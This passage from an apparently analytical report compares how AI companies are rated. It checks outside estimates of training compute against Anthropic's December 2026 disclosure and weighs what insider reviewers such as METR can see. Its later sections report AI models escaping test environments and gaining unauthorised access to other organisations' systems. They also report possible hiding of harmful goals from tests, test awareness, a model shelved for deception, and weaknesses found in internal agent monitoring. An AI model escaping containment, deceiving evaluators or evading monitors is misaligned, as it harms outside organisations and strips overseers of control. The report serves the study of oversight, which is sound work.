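- Measurement: they cover the same category but assess it differently. For example, one agency might judge a company's labour practices by staff turnover and another by the number of labour cases against it, as MIT Sloan explains.
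- Weight: they give the same category different importance.

Measurement accounted for 56 percent of the divergence, scope for 38 percent and weight for only 6 percent.

A full analysis of this kind isn't possible for AI ratings because the rating bodies cover too few of the same companies and don't publish scores in common categories. The published figures still allow some rough checks.

SaferAI and the AI Safety Index disagree about Google DeepMind and Meta, probably mostly because they differ in scope. SaferAI assesses only safety frameworks and puts Meta one percentage point ahead. In the Index's domain for frameworks, Google DeepMind has a C and Meta a C-, a difference of 0.3 grade points. The gaps across all six domains add up to 5.4 points, so frameworks contribute only about a twentieth of Google DeepMind's lead. Information sharing and current harms, which SaferAI doesn't rate, contribute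 the most.

DeepSeek's rank also depends on what each index covers. It comes fourth of eight in the transparency index but seventh in the AI Safety Index. The transparency index has many indicators on training data, computing power and usage, which the AI Safety Index doesn't cover. The AI Safety Index devotes much more of its assessment to safety plans and governance, and DeepSeek hasn't published a safety framework.

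Raters measure differently even when they assess only frameworks. Stelling and colleagues deduct points for phrases such as "may be updated if deemed necessary", which are common in Google DeepMind's framework, and credit Meta for more explicit commitments to model risks. They also ignore evidence outside the framework. For example, they gave Anthropic no credit for the open-ended testing for unknown risks it described in a 2022 paper, because the work might have been a discontinued experiment. Another rater could reasonably accept such a paper as evidence of what the company can do. SaferAI's own first ratings, from 2024, considered all public documents. Later ratings considered only frameworks, which made companies easier to compare because large companies publish far more than small ones.

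Category weights seem to matter little, as Berg and colleagues found for the agencies they studied. AI Lab Watch gives risk assessment a weight of 27 percent and planning 6 percent. If all seven of its categories counted equally, Anthropic would score 26 percent instead of 27, and the ranking would change only in that Meta and xAI would tie. Weights have little effect when the same companies lead in most categories, a pattern that a halo effect would also produce.

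### Ratings that share evidence

The two highest correlations in the comparison, 0.94 and 0.90, are between rankings that aren't independent, because they draw on much of the same material. For its domain on safety frameworks, the Future of Life Institute used SaferAI's indicators and the evidence SaferAI had collected. For existential safety, it used AI Lab Watch's record of companies' safety research and added newer work. The Institute's own reviewers did all the grading, so they could still reach different conclusions. But an omission in SaferAI's evidence could lower a company's rating from both bodies, and a reader might take the second low rating as confirmation of the first.

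Rating bodies can also have ties to the companies they rate. SaferAI helped G42, a technology company, write its safety framework, which then came third of 12 in SaferAI's ratings. Stelling and colleagues disclose SaferAI's role. G42 isn't in the AI Safety Index or the 2025 transparency index, so its high rank can't be checked against either.

Even rating bodies that collected all their evidence separately would lack the same facts about what happens inside AI companies. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), which scores companies on promises they made to the US government, reviews earlier ratings and finds that limited transparency about internal practices constrains all of them.

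## Public estimates checked against disclosed or re-measured figures

Expert grades are hard to check because nobody can look up the true quality of a company's governance. Outsiders' estimates of training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, can be compared with a true figure that the developer can calculate from its own records. Most leading developers keep this figure secret for competitive reasons, but in December 2026 Anthropic released enough information for a partial check of the estimates.

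### Why laws use training compute as a risk rating

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, calls training compute "a useful proxy" for what a model can do. Developers can also calculate it before anyone tests the finished model. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) recommends using it as a first filter, with models above a threshold getting closer scrutiny, such as capability tests and risk assessments, which help decide what safeguards those models need.

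The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations has "high-impact capabilities" and so poses a systemic risk, a class separate from the Act's classes for AI systems. According to *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025), a provider can contest the presumption with evidence about the model's capabilities, and the Commission can also designate a model on its own initiative. An outsider who knew the exact compute could therefore still get the legal class wrong.

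California's frontier AI law, SB 53, sets a threshold of 10²⁶ training operations. The National Law Review reports that anyone who has trained a model above that threshold, or started to, is a "frontier developer", and that the strictest duties apply to those with annual revenue above $500 million. The label applies to the company, so one model above the threshold is enough.

Compute is only a rough guide to danger. The Carnegie Endowment (2025), a think tank, pointed out that DeepSeek's latest models fell below California's compute threshold, although US government tests had found them far easier to hijack and jailbreak than similar American models. More capable models also don't always take more compute to train. Epoch AI infers in *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 but GPT-6 probably won't* that OpenAI trained GPT-5 with less compute than its predecessor.

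### How outsiders estimate it

Epoch AI's *Estimation*, the guide to its database of models, describes three methods. One starts from the hardware:

compute = chips × training time in seconds × peak operations per second × utilisation

Utilisation is the share of a chip's peak speed that training achieves, typically 30 to 50 percent in large runs. OpenAI wrote that iGPT-L, a version of its 2020 image model ImageGPT, took roughly 2,500 days of work on one V100 chip. To estimate the training operations, Epoch AI assumed a utilisation of 0.3 and a number format in which the chip peaks at 125 trillion operations per second. The result is 2,500 × 86,400 × 1.25 × 10¹⁴ × 0.3, or about 8.1 × 10²¹ operations.

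Guessing a utilisation of 0.5 when the true figure is 0.3 makes the estimate only 1.7 times too high. The number of chips and the length of the run matter more when the developer discloses neither. If an outsider assumes that a company ran 50,000 chips for 116 days, each with a peak of 10¹⁵ operations per second and a utilisation of 0.4, the estimate is 2 × 10²⁶ operations. If the company really used half as many chips for half as long, the true figure is 0.5 × 10²⁶, a quarter of the estimate.

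Another method counts the operations from the size of the model and its training data:

compute = 6 × parameters × tokens

Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside a model, and tokens are the word fragments it learns from. Processing one token takes about two operations per parameter, and working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more. If a model activates only some of its parameters for each token, only those count. Epoch AI prefers this method when it has the necessary details, because it doesn't require guessing the hardware utilisation.

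Outsiders can estimate a model's parameter count well when its design is public. Epoch AI's layer-by-layer count for the original transformer, the 2017 design behind today's language models, gives 210 million parameters, and its developers reported 213 million. But for most leading commercial models, outsiders know neither the design nor the amount of training data. The newsletter article *Claude Opus 4.6 Reasons More Over Harder Problems* lists that model's parameter count, architecture and training details as undisclosed.

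Epoch AI then fits a curve to the test scores and known compute of other models, and reads off how much compute a model with a given score probably needed. This assumes that the model's developer trains about as efficiently as the developers of the other models.

An outsider's estimate also has to cover the same operations as the legal definition. The EU's total includes fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic training data, according to PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines*. Epoch AI excludes fine-tuning from its main figure and records it separately. A model accurately estimated at just below 10²⁵ under Epoch AI's definition could therefore be above 10²⁵ under the EU's.

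### When a poor estimate still gives the right class

Epoch AI labels its estimates "confident", "likely" or "speculative", with 90 percent intervals that extend by a factor of three, ten and 31 respectively in either direction. Its estimate for GPT-4 is speculative because it rests on second-hand reports about the hardware and the length of the training run.

An estimate of 2 × 10²⁶ that may be wrong by a factor of three covers a range from about 0.7 × 10²⁶ to 6 × 10²⁶. California's threshold lies inside that range, so the model's class there is uncertain, but the EU's threshold is far below the range, so the error doesn't affect its class under EU rules. The table extends the example to all three labels. Its last two columns assume that errors follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, so an estimate is as likely to be double the true value as half of it.

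| Label for an estimate of 2 × 10²⁶ | 90 percent interval | Chance that the model is above 10²⁶ | Chance that it is above 10²⁵ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confident (factor of 3) | 0.7 to 6 × 10²⁶ | 85% | over 99.9% |
| Likely (factor of 10) | 0.2 to 20 × 10²⁶ | 69% | 98% |
| Speculative (factor of 31) | 0.06 to 62 × 10²⁶ | 63% | 92% |

A poor estimate can therefore still classify a model reliably if it is far enough from the threshold. Even the speculative estimate probably places the model on the correct side of a 10²⁵ threshold, but for a threshold of 10²⁶ it is not much better than chance.

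### Anthropic's disclosure of December 2026

On 4 December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that the company had trained most of the Claude models it released that year with under 10²⁶ operations, and many with considerably less. He added that public estimates had typically been too high. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish made the same points that day, according to a Chinese news report, IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). On the forum LessWrong, backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, noted McCandlish's clarification that the figure includes the later stages of training, such as reinforcement learning.

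Anthropic gave a single upper bound for most of its models and didn't name the exceptions. A fair check needs a public estimate for a specific Claude model released in 2026, and few exist.

The closest match comes from Vladimir Nesov's reply to backslashN's post. He had earlier guessed that Anthropic used 3 × 10²⁶ operations for the initial training of the Opus 4 series. EarlyTerms' *Claude Opus 4.6* dates Opus 4.6 to February 2026 and Opus 4.7 to April, so the disclosure covers the right period for those two. Nesov now thinks versions 4.5 to 4.8 were probably below 10²⁶. If he is right, his earlier guess was more than three times the actual figure, and adding the later training stages, which his guess left out, widens the gap.

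That error would put the models in the wrong class at California's threshold of 10²⁶, but the old guess probably still put them in the right class at the EU's threshold of 10²⁵. McCandlish expects a threshold of 10²⁵ to bring more Claude models under regulation, which suggests that some of them fall between the two thresholds. We can't confirm this for Opus 4.6 or 4.7, because "considerably less" than 10²⁶ could also mean less than 10²⁵.

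Nesov's revision shows how much depends on guesses about the inputs. The last row of the table applies the formula for counting operations to his figures:

| | Earlier guess | After the disclosure |
|---|---|---|
| Active parameters | 650 billion | 450 billion |
| Training tokens per parameter | 120 | 60 |
| Operations | 3.0 × 10²⁶ | 0.7 × 10²⁶ |

Neither input changed by more than a factor of two, but the two changes together cut the total by a factor of four. The number of parameters counts twice in this calculation because Nesov assumes that a larger model also gets proportionally more data. He chose the new inputs to fit Anthropic's statement, so their agreement with it is not evidence that they are right.

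Other public figures are harder to check. EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026) reports that on 30 November, four days before the disclosure, the former White House adviser associated leading frontier models with roughly 10²⁷ operations. That is more than ten times too high for most of the year's Claude models, but Sacks didn't name a model and may have had larger ones in mind. A commenter on *My picture of the present in AI* estimated that Anthropic's Mythos model has about 10 trillion parameters, based on the memory of the chips it probably runs on. Nesov thinks Mythos may be one of the exceptions, in which case the disclosure can't be used to check estimates of its compute.

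Outsiders did not always place Claude above the threshold of 10²⁶ training operations. In October 2025, the Carnegie Endowment reported that analysts thought only a few models exceeded it, and named OpenAI and xAI as the developers. It expected other major developers to cross the threshold soon. Anthropic may have crossed it with one or two models, but not with most of those it released in 2026.

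### Why the estimates were too high

Anthropic says that the estimates were typically too high. Random errors would have made about half of them too low, so this points to a shared cause. McCandlish credits much of the recent progress to better algorithms and believes that Anthropic trains more efficiently than its competitors. If so, everyone who infers compute from test scores using the same curve would overestimate Anthropic's compute. For example, if Anthropic needs a third of the usual compute to reach a given score, a model that took 0.7 × 10²⁶ operations to train would be estimated at about 2 × 10²⁶.

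The disclosure gives only an upper bound, so it can show that an estimate is too high but not that one is too low. An estimate of 10²⁴ for the same model would be consistent with the bound even if the true figure were 9 × 10²⁵. Anthropic also didn't say which public estimates it meant, so nobody can calculate their average error or the share that gave the wrong class.

The company also has an interest in the subject. McCandlish used the figures to argue that a threshold of 10²⁶ alone misses capable models, and Anthropic has recommended 10²⁵ since June 2026. But the argument isn't obviously self-serving, because he expects the lower threshold to affect Anthropic more than most developers. A regulator can check the numbers more easily than the public can. A provider must notify the Commission and explain how it estimated the compute within two weeks of reaching the EU's threshold or expecting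 to reach it, according to PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice*.

Estimates that are too high can also distort forecasts, because a forecaster who starts from them will count too many models above a fixed threshold. Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, predicted that between 103 and 306 models would exceed 10²⁵ operations by the end of 2028. Epoch AI concluded from its own projections that regulators would have to handle a large number of models or raise their thresholds over time. Anthropic now proposes the opposite for California. Both positions can be reasonable, because more computing power pushes models above a fixed threshold while better algorithms let capable models stay below it.

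### Test scores that outsiders can measure again

Outsiders can run a public test on a model themselves instead of inferring its score. Epoch AI did this with GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions. It compared its own result with the published score for the best-performing model it had tested from each of eight developers. The models date from 2023 to 2025.

| Model | Published score (%) | Epoch AI's score (%) | Difference | Standard error |
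|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 85.7 | 84.5 | +1.2 | 2.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 74.9 | 73.2 | +1.7 | 3.2 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 71.5 | 71.7 | −0.2 | 3.2 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 69.8 | 67.0 | +2.8 | 2.8 |
| Grok 4 | 87.5 | 87.0 | +0.5 | 2.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 86.4 | 84.8 | +1.6 | 2.6 |
| Qwen 3 | 71.1 | 70.7 | +0.4 | 2.7 |
| Mistral Large | 48.6 | 51.3 | −2.7 | 2.7 |

None of the eight differences is larger than one standard error, and a difference normally has to reach about two standard errors to be statistically significant. Epoch AI concludes that developers rarely overstate their scores systematically. The largest difference is under three percentage points, whereas Nesov's guess about Opus was probably wrong by a factor of three or more.

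The test could easily miss a small exaggeration, because with these standard errors a developer could add about four to six points to its score before the difference became significant. Excluding Mistral's score, which came from a third party, six of the seven developer-reported scores are higher than Epoch AI's, and all seven together average 1.1 points higher. If each score were equally likely to be higher or lower than Epoch AI's, at least six of the seven would be higher about 6 percent of the time, so this is at most a weak hint of exaggeration.

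Much of the standard error probably comes from the small number of questions (198). Epoch AI and the developers used the same questions, so comparing their results question by question could detect smaller gaps. Epoch AI cautions that its method may be biased and that the result covers only one test and one model per developer.

### What can be measured again and what must be inferred

Anyone with access to a model and the test questions can check its score by repeating the test. If two results differ, the testers can compare their settings and run it again. Training, however, happened in the past inside a company's data centre. Outsiders can't tell from the finished model how much compute was used, because a long run with ordinary methods and a short run with better ones can produce equally good models.

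Anyone can count the exact number of parameters in a model that the developer lets people download. But the file doesn't show how many tokens the developer trained it on, so outsiders have to guess that input to the formula.

Outside testing can also fill a gap in the public record. Mistral hadn't published a GPQA score for its model, so a rater working only from the company's documents would have recorded the score as missing. Epoch AI ran the test and got 51.3 percent. It couldn't have tested a model that Mistral kept internal.

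## What reviewers with inside access can see

A company can give reviewers access to models and records that outside raters never see. If the two groups separately rated the same system, comparing their ratings would show how much the outsiders miss.

### No direct comparison so far

No published study seems to have had insiders and outsiders separately fill in the same rubric for the same AI systems. Companies' replies to the Foundation Model Transparency Index come close, but company staff see the outsiders' draft scores before they respond.

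METR, a non-profit that evaluates advanced AI models, has collected half of what such a study would need. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes a pilot in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave it access to their most capable internal models and answered a detailed questionnaire about the models' abilities and how the companies themselves use and monitor AI. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) reports that the answers contained information missing from public documents. If two outsiders answered the same questions from public documents alone, researchers could count the questions they left blank or got wrong and check whether they agreed with each other.

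Until someone does this, the best evidence comes from METR's reviews of Anthropic's own risk reports.

### What Anthropic showed METR

Anthropic has published several reports on sabotage risk, the risk that a model acting on its own contributes significantly to a later catastrophe. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) covers Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. METR received the unredacted report, an internal critique by another Anthropic team, sample test data, and the evidence behind an earlier company decision about a model's risk level. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) covers Opus 4.6. This time METR received five passages that Anthropic had removed from the public version, a draft of the internal critique, and answers to more than two dozen questions.

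In 2025, METR also asked Anthropic to confirm a list of assumptions about how it had trained and tested the model. Anthropic's first answer about one of them was probably wrong, even though it came from inside the company. Anthropic said that training had put negligible pressure on the model's written reasoning, the text it produces while working towards an answer. Such pressure matters because it can teach a model to hide what it is doing. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated, found that the pressure may not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report.

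METR then tried to check the company's answers by interviewing employees who hadn't seen them. This would have been a form of double scoring inside the company, but METR managed to interview only one employee before publishing, and it noticed no substantial inconsistencies.

### Which claims METR accepted

METR agreed with Anthropic's main conclusion both times: the risk was low for Opus 4 and 4.1, and "very low but not negligible" for Opus 4.6. It also gave a verdict on each supporting claim, which we can count:

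| METR's verdict | Opus 4 and 4.1 (October 2025) | Opus 4.6 (March 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Agree | 14 | 9 |
| Mostly agree | 2 | 5 |
| Uncertain | 0 | 1 |
| Disagree | 0 | 0 |
| **All claims** | **16** | **15** |
| Claims with a significant flaw in the reasoning | 3 | 8 |

METR was uncertain whether Opus 4.6 was "very unlikely" to be able to hide harmful goals from Anthropic's tests, partly because the model may recognise when someone is testing it.

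The comparison unfairly makes the second report look weaker than the first. The 2025 column covers a report that Anthropic had already revised after METR's comments, whereas the 2026 column covers the first version METR received. When Anthropic revised the 2026 report, METR dropped two significant issues and six minor ones.

The table also doesn't measure reliability, because METR was judging Anthropic's arguments, much as the second annotators of the AI Agent Index checked other people's entries. A team estimating the risk from the raw evidence might have agreed less with Anthropic.

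METR has criticized the evidence more than the conclusions. In May 2026, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's argument that Opus 4.6 and less capable models posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research and development. METR accepted the conclusion but would probably have rejected it based on the evidence in the report alone. Later evidence persuaded it, including its own tests and the lack of public reports that the model had automated any important field. METR also found that Anthropic's summary of a staff survey had counted a missing answer as a "no", an error that nobody could detect from the summary alone.

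Reviewers with inside access also rely on the public record. METR would have been less confident about the sabotage risk from Opus 4.6 if people hadn't already been using the model for weeks without a major incident. A model that a company hasn't released has no such record.

### What readers of the public version could not judge

METR considered Anthropic's redactions in both sabotage reports reasonable. In the 2026 review, it added that the redacted passages had little influence on its conclusions. On particular points, though, unpublished information did change its view:

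| Unpublished information | Effect on METR's view |
|---|---|
| How Opus 4.1 differed from Opus 4 | It accepted that the low-risk conclusion also covered Opus 4.1 |
| How the scale and training of Opus 4.6 differed from those of Opus 4.5 | It drew little reassurance from the behaviour of Opus 4.5 |
| Results of Anthropic's checks for harmful incentives in its training tasks | It downgraded a significant issue to a minor one |
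| Flaws in a published test, on which Opus 4.6 had probably done worse than reported | It worried slightly less about the ability tested, but slightly more about errors in other tests |

The changes went in both directions. Without this information, an outsider might have been too suspicious of the training tasks and too easily reassured by the older model. Missing evidence can therefore make outsiders either too harsh or too lenient, so no simple adjustment to their scores would correct for it.

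Some weaknesses could be found without inside access. Anthropic's risk report on Opus 4.6 stated that none of 16 surveyed employees thought the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, even with better tools. But the public system card disclosed that three had first said this was likely and two had said it was already possible. All five changed their answers after the company followed up with them, and METR suspected that the follow-up might have put pressure on them. An outsider who read only the risk report would have missed this disagreement among employees.

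### When the private version was less certain

In August 2026, Anthropic publicly reported that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version was less definite. Anthropic's central estimate was just under two and more likely too high than too low, but the company thought it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one indicator in the private report and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

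A doubling is also the level Anthropic has used to define a dramatic acceleration. Two outsiders who relied on the public sentence would have put the company below that level, whereas a reader of the private version would have found the case too close to call. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but finds it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

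Even with inside access, METR could give only a rough estimate of how fast Anthropic was improving its models. METR staff spent 11 weeks at the company, interviewed about 15 employees and examined internal data on test scores, computing power and staffing. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR put the pace on well-specified tasks at probably about twice the earlier rate, but wouldn't have been surprised if it were 1.3 or 3 times that rate. The benchmark estimate behind this was 1.9 times for Anthropic's models, but 1.4 times when METR included models from other developers.

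Outsiders had already struggled with an earlier Anthropic figure, a fourfold gain in staff productivity from a model called Mythos Preview. In Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, the author can't tell what Anthropic meant. One reading is that AI helped as much as if employees had done everything four times as fast. The author converts that kind of gain into a rough estimate of how much faster AI improves overall:

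speed-up in AI progress = ⅔ × (speed-up in labour)^0.55 + ⅓

The exponent is below 1 because research also needs computing power, which stays the same. The two fractions reflect a guess that two-thirds of progress comes from better algorithms and the rest from larger training runs. A fourfold gain in labour would make progress about 1.75 times as fast. The author's guess for the gain in labour is 1.55, which gives about 1.2 by the same formula. Because the survey result lacked a clear definition, outsiders were unsure whether AI was speeding up progress by 20 percent or 75 percent.

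The author also believes that well-informed Anthropic employees would put the gain in labour closer to 1.5 than to 4. If so, the published figure doesn't reflect those insiders' views, but the author's belief is an outsider's impression and not a survey finding.

### Evaluators who work inside the company

In an embedded assessment, independent evaluators get much the same access as employees, usually in the company's offices. Charnock and colleagues, whose paper appeared in September 2026, describe three forms of access:

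| Form of access | Examples | What evaluators can learn |
|---|---|---|
| Infrastructure | Monitoring systems, internal models, restrictions on AI agents | Whether safeguards work in practice |
| Personnel | Interviews, meetings, internal messages | What staff do but haven't written down, and where their accounts differ from the company's |
| Documents | Incident logs, test records, board minutes | Whether the evidence supports the company's claims |

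They recommend combining all three sources so that evaluators can check each against the others. For example, an incident log might show that the company's monitoring flagged a problem, and an interview might reveal that nobody looked at the alert for a week.

Charnock and colleagues also distinguish four levels of publication:

- nothing at all
- a statement that the assessment took place, with its purpose and dates
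- a summary of the findings, the access given and the main limitations
- a detailed report with methods, evidence and unresolved questions

A bare statement could make a rating based on public documents worse if the rater takes a company's participation as evidence of good practice. A summary gives the evaluators' conclusion, but only a detailed report lets the rater check the reasoning. Charnock and colleagues recommend detailed reports at least every quarter. They think companies should be able to redact sensitive information, but not findings that are merely unfavourable, and that evaluators should state whether a redaction affects their conclusions.

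METR carried out the first such assessment in March 2026, when one staff member spent three weeks testing part of Anthropic's system for monitoring its internal AI agents. The tests revealed several previously unknown weaknesses, one of which METR considered "highly non-obvious" to anyone without specific knowledge of Anthropic's systems. An Anthropic employee who rated the monitoring a month earlier could therefore have been as wrong as an outsider.

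In July and August, METR and Redwood Research investigated an incident at OpenAI in which internal models escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems. The evaluators' visit was planned for two days but lasted six. They had about 1,300 transcripts and 1.2 million message-board entries to analyse, and delegated much of the work to AI agents that were often unreliable. They couldn't question the model involved or look directly at the relevant infrastructure data. Inside access can vary widely, so a reader needs to know which records the evaluators saw.

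Anthropic has since broadened reviewers' access, announcing employee-like access for a METR team on 15 October 2026 in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). 春夏冬 (2026) reports in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* that the team has six members and that Anthropic can't veto publication of their risk analysis. Anthropic could block a review entirely under the previous terms, which still applied when Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They worked only from the company's internal report. Anthropic redacted nothing from their review, and the reviewers didn't change any conclusions before publication.

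### Events that companies knew about first

In July 2026, the Future of Life Institute graded companies on evidence collected up to 3 June. OpenAI came first for risk assessment because it ran a wide range of tests and worked with external testers. The Hugging Face incident also happened in July, which shows how quickly a published grade can become outdated. The incident doesn't prove the grade wrong, because a company can test its models thoroughly and still fail to contain them during the tests.

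OpenAI also paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited internet access. The company's account, *Managing frontier AI risk*, dates from November. The July grades came before this lapse, and a rating published in late September could have reflected it only if the rater had known about it. But the Hugging Face incident was public by then, so a careful rater could have marked OpenAI down for weak containment without knowing of the new lapse.

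The public learned on 28 September that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model planned for October. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that the model had fallen short of the company's standards in tests of whether it behaves as intended. The evidence was internal, so an outsider couldn't have rated the model correctly beforehand except by luck. Even now, one rater might lower OpenAI's grade because it had built a more deceptive model, while another might raise it because the tests worked and the company acted on them.

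On 24 November, Axios reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had models far more powerful than their public ones, and that these models had been hard to control in internal tests. Earlier ratings could have reflected a little of this, because Anthropic's August risk report, which covered events up to 15 July, discussed an unreleased model. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, a commentary on that report, thezvi (2026) could only guess whether the company was holding the model back because it was too specialised or too dangerous. A rater could have recorded that such a model existed, but not how risky it was.

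This gap may widen. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025. They report that 17 expected companies or governments to increasingly reserve models with advanced coding or research abilities for internal use. By the paper's other count, only half of the 20 who answered clearly expected companies to keep such models internal, and another six gave a mixed answer. That half is still more than the 20 percent who expected public release.

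Insiders can also find out about problems late. After the OpenAI incident, Anthropic disclosed three cases in which its models had reached the internet during security tests and gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. Anthropic hadn't noticed them at first, so even a reviewer who knew everything the company knew at that point would have missed them.

We can't calculate an error rate for outsider ratings from such cases, because we know only about the ones that became public. Suppose ten internal facts that contradict public ratings emerge in a year. These known errors would make up 50 percent of the ratings if outsiders made 20 that year, but 1 percent if they made 1,000. The true number of errors could be much higher, since other contradictory facts may still be secret. Ratings that inside evidence would confirm rarely make the news. To estimate a rate, researchers would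 need to choose systems or claims at random and check each one from the inside.

### What limits inside reviews

Reviewers depend on the company for access. Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR has too few staff, isn't meaningfully independent and has no authority that Anthropic couldn't withdraw. METR acknowledges that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of them. It also discloses that the companies it has assessed have provided access and free tokens for using their models. METR took no payment from Anthropic for the 11-week assessment.

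METR has criticised Anthropic despite these ties. It called the evidence in one report inadequate and disputed the company's position on its early-warning threshold in another. But readers can't know whether a reviewer with fewer ties would have been more critical.

Charnock and colleagues warn that a company may also be more willing to commission a review when it expects a good result. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, which oversees Anthropic, can request an external review of the company's risk reports, but according to thezvi it hadn't requested one for the August report.

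Redaction limits what the public gains from inside access. METR could publish its main conclusions about risk from its 11-week study, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR lists the important evidence that it could and couldn't discuss, so readers know roughly what is missing, but they still have to trust METR's judgement of it. Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR also didn't have unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models.

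The 11-week study also had few reviewers, the equivalent of two and a half people working full-time. No second team seems to have reviewed the same unpublished material separately, so nobody knows how reliable inside reviews are. METR's access may make its ratings more accurate than an outsider's, but another team with the same access might weigh the evidence differently.

Insiders also disagree among themselves, as they did in the staff survey on Opus 4.6. METR reports that much of the redacted evidence on the pace of research had several plausible interpretations, and that Anthropic's own researchers were very unsure how to combine it. On such questions, an outsider's rating could match one Anthropic researcher's view and contradict another's, so there may be no single inside view to check it against.

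### Why companies withhold information and who could see it

Anthropic says it doesn't publish everything relevant to safety because some of it could help malicious actors and some, such as details of computing power and training, is commercially sensitive. It said its redactions from the 11-week study were meant to remove information that could speed up other developers. But what counts as sensitive can change quickly. In December, Anthropic published an upper limit on the computing power behind most of its 2026 models.

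Companies also have self-interested reasons to limit evaluators' access. Embedded evaluators may find embarrassing failures or hold evidence that a court can demand. Charnock and colleagues cite a federal court's order that the bank Capital One hand over a security consultant's report on a data breach. While assessments remain voluntary, a company that invites evaluators in takes on risks that its competitors can avoid by refusing.

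*What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) proposes that companies give different audiences different amounts of detail about the models they use for their own research and operations. The disclosures would cover the models' abilities, uses, safeguards and governance. For example, a company would state which tasks the models perform, how long they work without human direction, and what share of changes to its training software a human expert reviews.

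The public would get summaries, while regulators and trusted third parties would get the sensitive details under confidentiality agreements. For example, a company could tell the public that its models help write training software, and tell an auditor which parts. It could also give some facts to auditors first and publish them after a short delay, when competitors would gain less from them.

Such summaries would give outside raters more to work with, but they might not accurately reflect the full reports. The phrase "not yet by a factor of 2" was a public summary of a more detailed private report, and it left out the uncertainty that mattered most. An auditor who has read both versions could check whether the summary is fair, as METR did in that case.

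The law already requires some disclosure to governments. California's SB 53 requires large developers to assess catastrophic risk from their internal use of models and to send summaries to the state, normally every quarter. Illinois's SB 315 goes further by requiring a yearly independent audit of whether large developers comply with its rules on safety frameworks. According to the proposal, neither SB 53 nor the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models specifies which facts about internal use companies must make public.
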